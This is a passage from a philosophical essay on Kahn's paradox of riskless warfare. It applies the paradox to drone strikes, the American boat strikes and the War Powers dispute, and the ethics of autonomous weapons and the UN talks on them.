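Simpson, who has some sympathy for Kahn, doubts that a powerful state must always switch to police rules. He imagines a hostile army camped near the border of a much stronger state, preparing to attack. An army at war would be allowed to bomb the camp, but police who knew that everyone in a building was planning a killing spree would not be allowed to bomb the building. They would have to attempt arrests or wait for the violence to start, and either course would bring officers within range of people ready to fight. A state that switched to police rules would face the same danger, because the weaker side was harmless only while the stronger side used its superior weapons.

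The Iraq War gives this some support. By Kaempf's figures, 139 American soldiers died between the invasion in March 2003 and President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech on 1 May, and the total had reached 4,422 by August 2012. The occupation lasted far longer than the invasion and was never simply police work, but defeating the Iraqi army did not make Iraq safe to police.

Simpson's objection also shows that Kahn's principle can lead in a circle. If making arrests puts officers in danger, reciprocal risk returns, and the permission to kill as soldiers seems to return with it. The state could then send in aircraft, which would remove both the risk and the permission. Kahn could avoid this by saying that a dangerous arrest is still police work, like a raid on an armed gang. But then reciprocal risk is not enough to turn violence into war, and he needs a further test, such as whether the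 two sides are political communities at war with each other.

The stronger state may also be the aggressor. Simpson objects that Kahn's scheme would still treat that state's soldiers as police and the people resisting them as criminals. The advice to police instead of fight makes sense only for a state that is entitled to use force.

In his 2013 article "Imagining Warfare", Kahn concludes that drone killing is neither war nor law enforcement. The operators run no risk, so they are not fighting a war as he understands it, and the targets get no arrest or trial, so nobody is enforcing the law. He likens the practice to regimes making their enemies disappear. This is consistent with his 2002 essay, where he argued that riskless warfare *must become* policing. In his later view, drone campaigns had stopped being war without adopting the restraints of police work.

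Kahn sees suicide attacks as the weaker side's response to this asymmetry. People who cannot reach the soldiers attacking them can still reach a market or an office tower, and by dying there they show a readiness for sacrifice that drone operators never have to show. Such attacks are awkward for the version of his argument that bases the licence to kill on willingness to die, because a suicide bomber fully meets that condition and the people in the market are still innocent. The version based on self-defence fits the case better, because the victims threatened nobody.

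Renic likewise expects a side that cannot hit soldiers to attack civilians instead. Vicars answers that the attacks on civilians may come first, since states often use drones against groups that were already carrying them out. He sees no reason to think such groups would stop if they could reach soldiers. Either way, this argument is about the consequences of riskless warfare. It gives a government a reason for caution but does not show that the drone strike wronged its target.

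### Drone operators under fire in Ukraine

Remote fighting is not always riskless. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides have relied heavily on small drones, whose crews usually work near the front because the drones have a short range. Each side tries to find the other's crews by their radio signals or launch sites, and attacks them with artillery and drones.

When a drone chases a soldier across a field, the soldier cannot harm its pilot, so the encounter is as one-sided as any drone strike in Pakistan. But the pilot may come under attack an hour later, and the two armies have killed many of each other's soldiers. In Kahn's terms, this pilot is in much the same position as a sniper.

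Enemark makes a similar point about wars between well-armed states, where long-range missiles and aircraft could reach operators at distant bases. A remote weapon makes war riskless only against an enemy who cannot reach the people using it. Kahn's argument therefore applies to only some of the campaigns in which states use drones, and is a poor reason to object to drones as a type of weapon.

### The boat strikes and the meaning of "hostilities"

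The American strikes on boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs come much closer to Kahn's case. The first, in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, killed eleven people, according to Harrison's *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder* (2026). Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts the strike of 30 November 2026 as the seventy-third that the military had disclosed, and cites an Associated Press report that the administration has offered little evidence that the dead were "narcoterrorists". A later strike brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

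Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without congressional approval must withdraw them within sixty days. That period began when President Trump notified Congress, two days after the first strike (Defense One, 2025). Shortly before it ended, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the law did not apply to the strikes, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn't apply to cartel strikes*.

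A senior official said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* that the operations did not amount to hostilities. The official's reason was that drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to harm any Americans.

The Obama administration had made a similar argument in 2011, when American aircraft and drones were attacking government forces in Libya. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, compares the two arguments. Obama's officials held that the strikes were not hostilities because the mission, the risk of escalation and the risk of harm to American forces were all limited. Enemark objects that this denied Congress the chance to consent, on the public's behalf, to the risk that Obama's optimism might prove wrong.

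On Kahn's view, an important difference between the two operations is that in Libya the United States was supporting local and allied forces in a war already under way, with the authority of the UN Security Council. It could therefore try to use Kahn's allowance for joining a fight in which reciprocal risk already exists. The boat crews were not already in such a fight with anyone.

Kahn and the administration both start from the fact that the targets cannot hurt the people attacking them, but they draw opposite conclusions. The administration argues that the lack of risk frees the president from having to stop after sixty days or ask Congress for more time, while Kahn argues that it restricts the attackers, who lose a soldier's permission to kill and have at most a police officer's.

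The War Powers Resolution concerns who within the American government decides to keep using force, while Kahn's principle concerns whom anyone may kill. A lawyer could therefore consistently hold that Congress has no say over the strikes and that they are still wrong. But the administration must also justify the killing itself, and for that it has claimed that the United States is in an armed conflict. It thus treats the strikes as part of a war when choosing targets, but not as hostilities that would require it to consult Congress. POGO, a watchdog group, criticises it for claiming an armed conflict while avoiding the War Powers Resolution.

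Kahn's principle counts against the claim that this is an armed conflict. If the crews pose no danger to American forces, the police column of the table applies, and the navy or coast guard should stop the boats, arrest the crews and bring them before a court. Someone can reject Kahn's premise and still think the strikes wrong. Harrison calls them summary executions without relying on reciprocal risk. On McMahan's account they would probably be wrong too, since a crew carrying drugs is not about to kill anyone and officers could often seize the cargo instead.

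Simpson's objection also applies here, because the crew could harm a boarding party but not a drone operator. But coast guards routinely board suspected smuggling boats, and accepting that danger does not give them a soldier's licence to kill everyone on board.

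## What autonomous weapons change

A person still decides when a drone fires, even if the crew is far from the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The moral dispute is mostly about weapons that would select people as targets, while some older autonomous weapons cause little controversy. For example, more than two dozen armed forces own guns that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, and an operator facing too many at once can switch the gun to an automatic mode that lets a computer pick the targets.

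### Kahn's argument with no operator

Kahn's 2002 essay bases the permission to kill on self-defence, and a machine has no life to defend. If a state sends only machines to fight and keeps its people out of the enemy's reach, nobody on its side can claim self-defence. McMahan concluded that on Kahn's account a war fought entirely by remote control "seems a moral impossibility", however important its cause, and the permission is even more clearly absent when there is no operator. Kahn's later version ties the licence to kill to a willingness to die, so it also gives no permission to a machine, which has no life to risk.

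Under Kahn's principle, a side loses its permission to kill when its own people are safe, and autonomous weapons do not always make them safe. Suppose infantry in an outpost are attacked every night and set up an autonomous gun to guard them while they sleep. Kahn's principle would allow the gun to fire, because the attackers endanger the soldiers it guards. The same principle would forbid a human drone operator to kill soldiers who cannot reach anyone on the operator's side. Kahn therefore gives no reason to object to autonomous weapons as a class, and in his view a state that already fights without risk by drone would be no less justified if it replaced the operators with software.

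### Whether a machine can tell whom it may kill

On the liability account, removing the operator raises no new problem of risk, because the morality of an attack depends on whether the weapon attacks only people who are liable to be attacked.

Supporters of what McMahan calls preprogrammed weapons expect them to tell combatants from civilians more reliably than soldiers can under the stress of battle. McMahan suspects that an enemy could easily defeat them. If the machine recognises soldiers by certain markings, soldiers will take the markings off. This tactic is dangerous against human troops, who may give up trying to tell people apart and kill everyone. A machine programmed to spare anyone who looks like a civilian would stop firing, and its owners would have to loosen the programming until it no longer distinguished soldiers from civilians. Programming it to attack anyone with a gun would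 not work in a country like the United States, where many civilians carry one.

Better machines might overcome some of these problems, but McMahan also objects that "there are no sensors that can detect moral liability to attack". If the revisionists are right, a legitimate target is someone responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Whether the harm is wrongful depends on whether the war is just, which even better sensors could not detect.

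Human eyes cannot detect a person's moral responsibility any more than a machine's sensors can. An infantryman who fires at a figure in enemy uniform has not investigated that person's responsibility. He relies on an earlier judgement that his own side's cause is just. A government could make that judgement before launching a machine, and leave the machine only to find enemy soldiers. McMahan's point counts against machines in particular only where a human would have done better, perhaps by noticing that one enemy soldier is a frightened boy looking for a way to surrender, or by refusing to fight in the war at all.

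The law requires less than McMahan does, since soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians whatever their own cause. Critics doubt that autonomous weapons can make even this distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that these critics misread the rule, which requires combatants not to "make civilians the object of attack" and not to attack indiscriminately. It adds that they overlook how armed forces are developing and using the weapons. A commander might comply with the rule even when using a fairly limited machine, by confining it to a stretch of sea where only warships sail.

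In a city, much more depends on what the machine can recognise. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, has argued that identifying combatants and recognising surrender take little more than object recognition, and has cited products with an accuracy of about 95 percent. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, trace one of these figures to a company's publicity and another to a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Even if the figures are right, they are little guide to how well a machine would perform in a street full of smoke. A machine that wrongly classed 5 percent of unarmed people as armed would pick out fifty people in an unarmed crowd of a thousand. Machine recognition keeps improving, however, so an objection that depends on today's error rates may not last.

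### Two armies of machines

Suppose one state invades another with an army of machines, and the defending state responds with its own. The soldiers who launch and repair the machines stay at bases far behind the fighting. As long as machines destroy only machines, nobody dies, and there is no killing to justify. If one side's machines then break through to a base where several hundred enemy soldiers are working, may they attack those soldiers?

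| Whom the machines reach | Kahn's account | The liability account |
|---|---|---|
| Invading soldiers who can still attack the defender's soldiers | Yes | Yes, if killing them is necessary to stop them |
| Invading soldiers who can now attack only the defender's towns | Not as soldiers, though police rules may allow force against an immediate threat | Yes, if killing them is necessary to stop them |
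| Invading soldiers with nothing left to launch | No | No, because killing them is no longer necessary |
| Defending soldiers who can still attack the invader's soldiers | Yes | No, because they are only resisting aggression |
| Defending soldiers with nothing left to launch | No | No |

Kahn's account oddly implies that the permission to kill can lapse at the breakthrough, just when it could first be used. While the battle between the machines is undecided, either army might reach the other side's soldiers, so both forces are in danger and the permission holds, but nobody is within range. Once one side wins, its machines can kill people, but its own people may no longer be in danger.

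A beaten army should be spared, but McMahan can explain why more simply, since killing people who can no longer do harm achieves nothing. The accounts differ over the missile crew that threatens only towns and over the soldiers of the invaded country. McMahan's liability account seems better to me on both, at least morally. Under it, the defender may protect its towns whether or not its own soldiers are at risk, and the invader has no right to kill people for fighting back.

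The laws of war forbid attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are wounded or have surrendered. Soldiers whose weapons cannot damage the machines they face might also deserve that status, even before they surrender, unless they can call on other forces. This would bring the law close to Kahn's verdict without relying on his claim that killing in war is self-defence.

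### Whether the duty to use drones extends to autonomous weapons

Strawser's 2010 paper answers six objections to drones, the first of which is that using them will lead to autonomous weapons, which have no human operator. This objection is weak, because a state can use drones and still keep a human in charge of its weapons. But Strawser's own principle of unnecessary risk seems to support going beyond drones. If a commander must take the pilot out of the aircraft when a safer means would do as well, the same principle may require taking the infantryman out of the building.

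*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on the principle in this way and describes drones as the latest in a line of weapons, from spears to planes, that have moved soldiers further from harm. Strawser has since written, with co-authors, that he finds the case for extending the duty compelling. He also sees a strong reason not to let machines make life-or-death decisions, but thinks it could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

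Extending the duty to autonomous weapons adds little protection when the alternative is a drone flown from a distant base, because its operator already faces almost no lethal risk. It matters more for crews near the front, as in Ukraine, because a drone that needs no radio link would give the enemy no signal to trace back to them. Even there, the duty applies to autonomous weapons only if being killed by one does not wrong the target, which opponents of these weapons dispute.

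### Rights and respect between enemies

Schwarz and Renic say that few, if any, opponents of autonomous weapons think killing is legitimate only if the killer's own life is at risk. Renic's earlier book did make risk central, but this was the risk to a whole force, not to each soldier. Opponents mostly object to the relation between the machine and the person it kills.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), come closest to Kahn, because they too start from the moral equality of combatants. They explain it as a kind of contract:

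1. People have a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and an army that protects its people's rights is such an institution.
2. Soldiers who volunteer can therefore be understood as ceding to enemy soldiers their right not to be attacked, and as gaining a right to attack them in return.
3. A person can cede a right in this way only to someone capable of bearing duties, which takes an understanding of the value of human life.
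4. A machine lacks that understanding, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality.
5. So no soldier has given a machine the right to attack, and an officer who sends one to choose human targets wrongs the people it kills.

An officer cannot pass on the right that enemy soldiers have ceded to officers. In Skerker and colleagues' analogy, a client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not allowed the accountant to send them to another firm.

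This argument does not depend on Kahn's premise. A missile officer on a submarine may be quite safe from the people he attacks, but on this view he is still permitted to kill them because he can grasp the gravity of what he is doing. Grasping it includes knowing that he and his fellow citizens are also "in principle vulnerable", which is a much weaker condition than being in danger. The contract would therefore allow much of the riskless warfare that Kahn condemns, but forbid the autonomous gun at the outpost, which he would allow. In the case of the two armies, the contract would never permit the machines to choose a soldier on either side as a target, but it would permit an officer watching through a machine's camera to choose one and fire.

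The three philosophers accept the reply that the machine is only a tool and the officer does the killing, but only for simple autonomous weapons. Sophisticated ones could follow the rules of war better than soldiers do, because they would make fewer errors of fact and react faster, but they would not understand why the rules matter. The philosophers think that using such a weapon amounts to handing over the task of killing. Their view has the awkward consequence that using a careful machine that checks for signs of surrender would wrong its targets in a way that using a cruder machine would not, so an army could escape the objection by building a worse weapon.

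Sparrow faces a similar difficulty in *Robots and respect*, where he argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. He grants that the strongest form of his argument depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, what respect requires is essentially a matter of convention. Conventions of respect are real, such as those against mistreating a corpse, but they can change as people get used to a practice.

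A revisionist would reject the contract at its second step, since soldiers defending their country have not given an invader any right to kill them. Skerker and colleagues want to explain why many people find killing by robot grotesque, and do not try to refute the revisionist. One of the three admits to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist.

### Killing as a system

Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin does, that machines can be free of anger and the other emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. Renic and Schwarz (2023) answer in *Crimes of Dispassion* that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. In the Second Boer War, Kitchener, who had commanded at Omdurman, cleared the country in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. His troops swept up women and children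 along with everything else that might sustain the guerrillas.

Campaigns like this put people into a category and then disregard them as individuals. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons do the same, because a system classifies its targets from sensor data and gives them no chance to show that they were misclassified. They also expect the people who run these weapons to lose some of their moral judgement as killing becomes routine and responsibility spreads across a system.

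This is a claim about effects, so it needs evidence about actual armies, and the colonial comparison gives only some. Kitchener's drives deliberately swept up civilians, whereas a designer could program a machine to spare them. Better evidence comes from Project Maven, an American system that suggests targets for humans to approve. Schwarz and Renic report that a user may sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" That looks like a loss of judgement, but it happens with a human in the loop, so a ban on machines that fire by themselves would not prevent it. The argument also does not depend on Kahn's premise, since an officer approving targets at that speed could be under missile attack at the time.

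### Responsibility and tolerable error

Sparrow's older objection is about responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. The designers built a machine that learns, so they could not predict what it would do. The commander did not order the attack. The machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that if a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, armies may not use such weapons.

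Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the idea that nobody is responsible for killings by autonomous weapons. (Thomas Simpson is not the Simpson who defends a version of Kahn's paradox.) They compare these weapons with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children committed because he gave weapons to people unfit to use them. They argue that generals and politicians who send out an unfit machine are responsible in the same way.

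They do think that some deaths may leave nobody to *blame*. An engineer builds a bridge to a tolerance level, meaning the loads and weather it should withstand. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone having done wrong. For medicines, the standard applies to the whole population of patients. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in a thousand, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug has failed. Regulators could set such a standard for autonomous weapons, and a machine that met it might still sometimes kill the wrong person.

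Simpson and Müller judge the weapons mainly by whether they redistribute risk fairly, and argue that some would. The comparison with bridges is weakest on this point, because the people who drive over a bridge benefit from it, while civilians in a war zone may gain nothing from the weapon. A sensible minimum would be that the weapon puts civilians in no more danger than human soldiers would on the same mission. If it saves soldiers by killing more civilians, it transfers risk from soldiers to civilians, and critics' complaint about the high-altitude bombing of Kosovo applies again.

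This defence does not answer Kahn's question, and was not meant to. Kahn asks what justifies killing a conscript who is the machine's intended target, and an acceptable error rate only limits how often the machine kills the wrong people.

### Wars that need fewer soldiers

Even with human operators, drones make it politically easier to use force. Walzer calls them a "dangerously tempting technology" because they let a government imagine a war in which none of its own soldiers die. He thinks American practice shows this temptation. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration was counting all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, which made it easier to call civilian deaths proportionate. American officials also tried to add drug dealers to the target list in Afghanistan, apparently until NATO allies stopped them. These examples fit Walzer's claim but don't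 prove it, since governments have also relaxed their rules for weapons that put their own soldiers at greater risk.

Drones still need about 170 people to maintain them and get them into the air, by Walzer's estimate, and any of those people might refuse. McMahan worries that weapons able to launch themselves and choose their own targets would let a few leaders fight a war without persuading anyone else to take part. Revisionists like him want soldiers to ask whether their war is just, in the hope that their consciences will prevent some unjust wars, but machines have no conscience. McMahan adds that nuclear weapons already allow a few people to wage war, but using them is so risky that leaders have seldom been tempted.

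This seems to me the strongest objection to autonomous weapons in particular. It does not depend on Kahn's paradox, because it would apply even if the state using the weapons were under constant bombardment. The loss from replacing soldiers depends on how often they refuse to fight, and McMahan believes that many have fought in wars they thought unjust. Programmers and mechanics would also still have to cooperate. But even if soldiers' refusal restrains aggression only weakly, that restraint is worth keeping if nothing replaces it.

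Strawser can reply that his duty applies only in a just war, and that it is hard to justify exposing soldiers to death now to make politicians hesitate later. Force that carries little risk for the side using it may also replace a larger war, if a state destroys one missile site instead of invading. These are good answers for a commander deciding how to carry out a single mission, but they help less with the decision to build an army of machines, because later governments will inherit it and Strawser's own principle rules out means that make the world worse.

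### Current use and the UN talks

Armed forces already use software to find and rank targets, as in Project Maven. Weapons that attack people on their own are much rarer. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not on a wide scale. The pressure to automate attacks comes largely from speed. Renic and Schwarz quote the American general John Murray, who asked in 2021 whether a human could choose which robots in a swarm to engage and make a hundred separate decisions.

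States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026), writing for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Early on 21 November, Russia still rejected the word "negotiate". The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding, and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

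Reciprocal risk does not appear in these accounts of the talks. ABC News describes the seven countries' proposal as an attempt to limit machines that kill without human control or accountability. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, is also about accountability. The drafts Løvold describes dealt with how far to clarify existing humanitarian law and whether to add new rules. The wider debate also includes an argument from dignity. Renic and Schwarz cite Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, who objected that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

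A treaty based on these concerns might require a human to choose every target. It would then ban the autonomous gun guarding the outpost, even though the people it protects are in danger every night, and allow a drone strike by an operator no enemy can reach.
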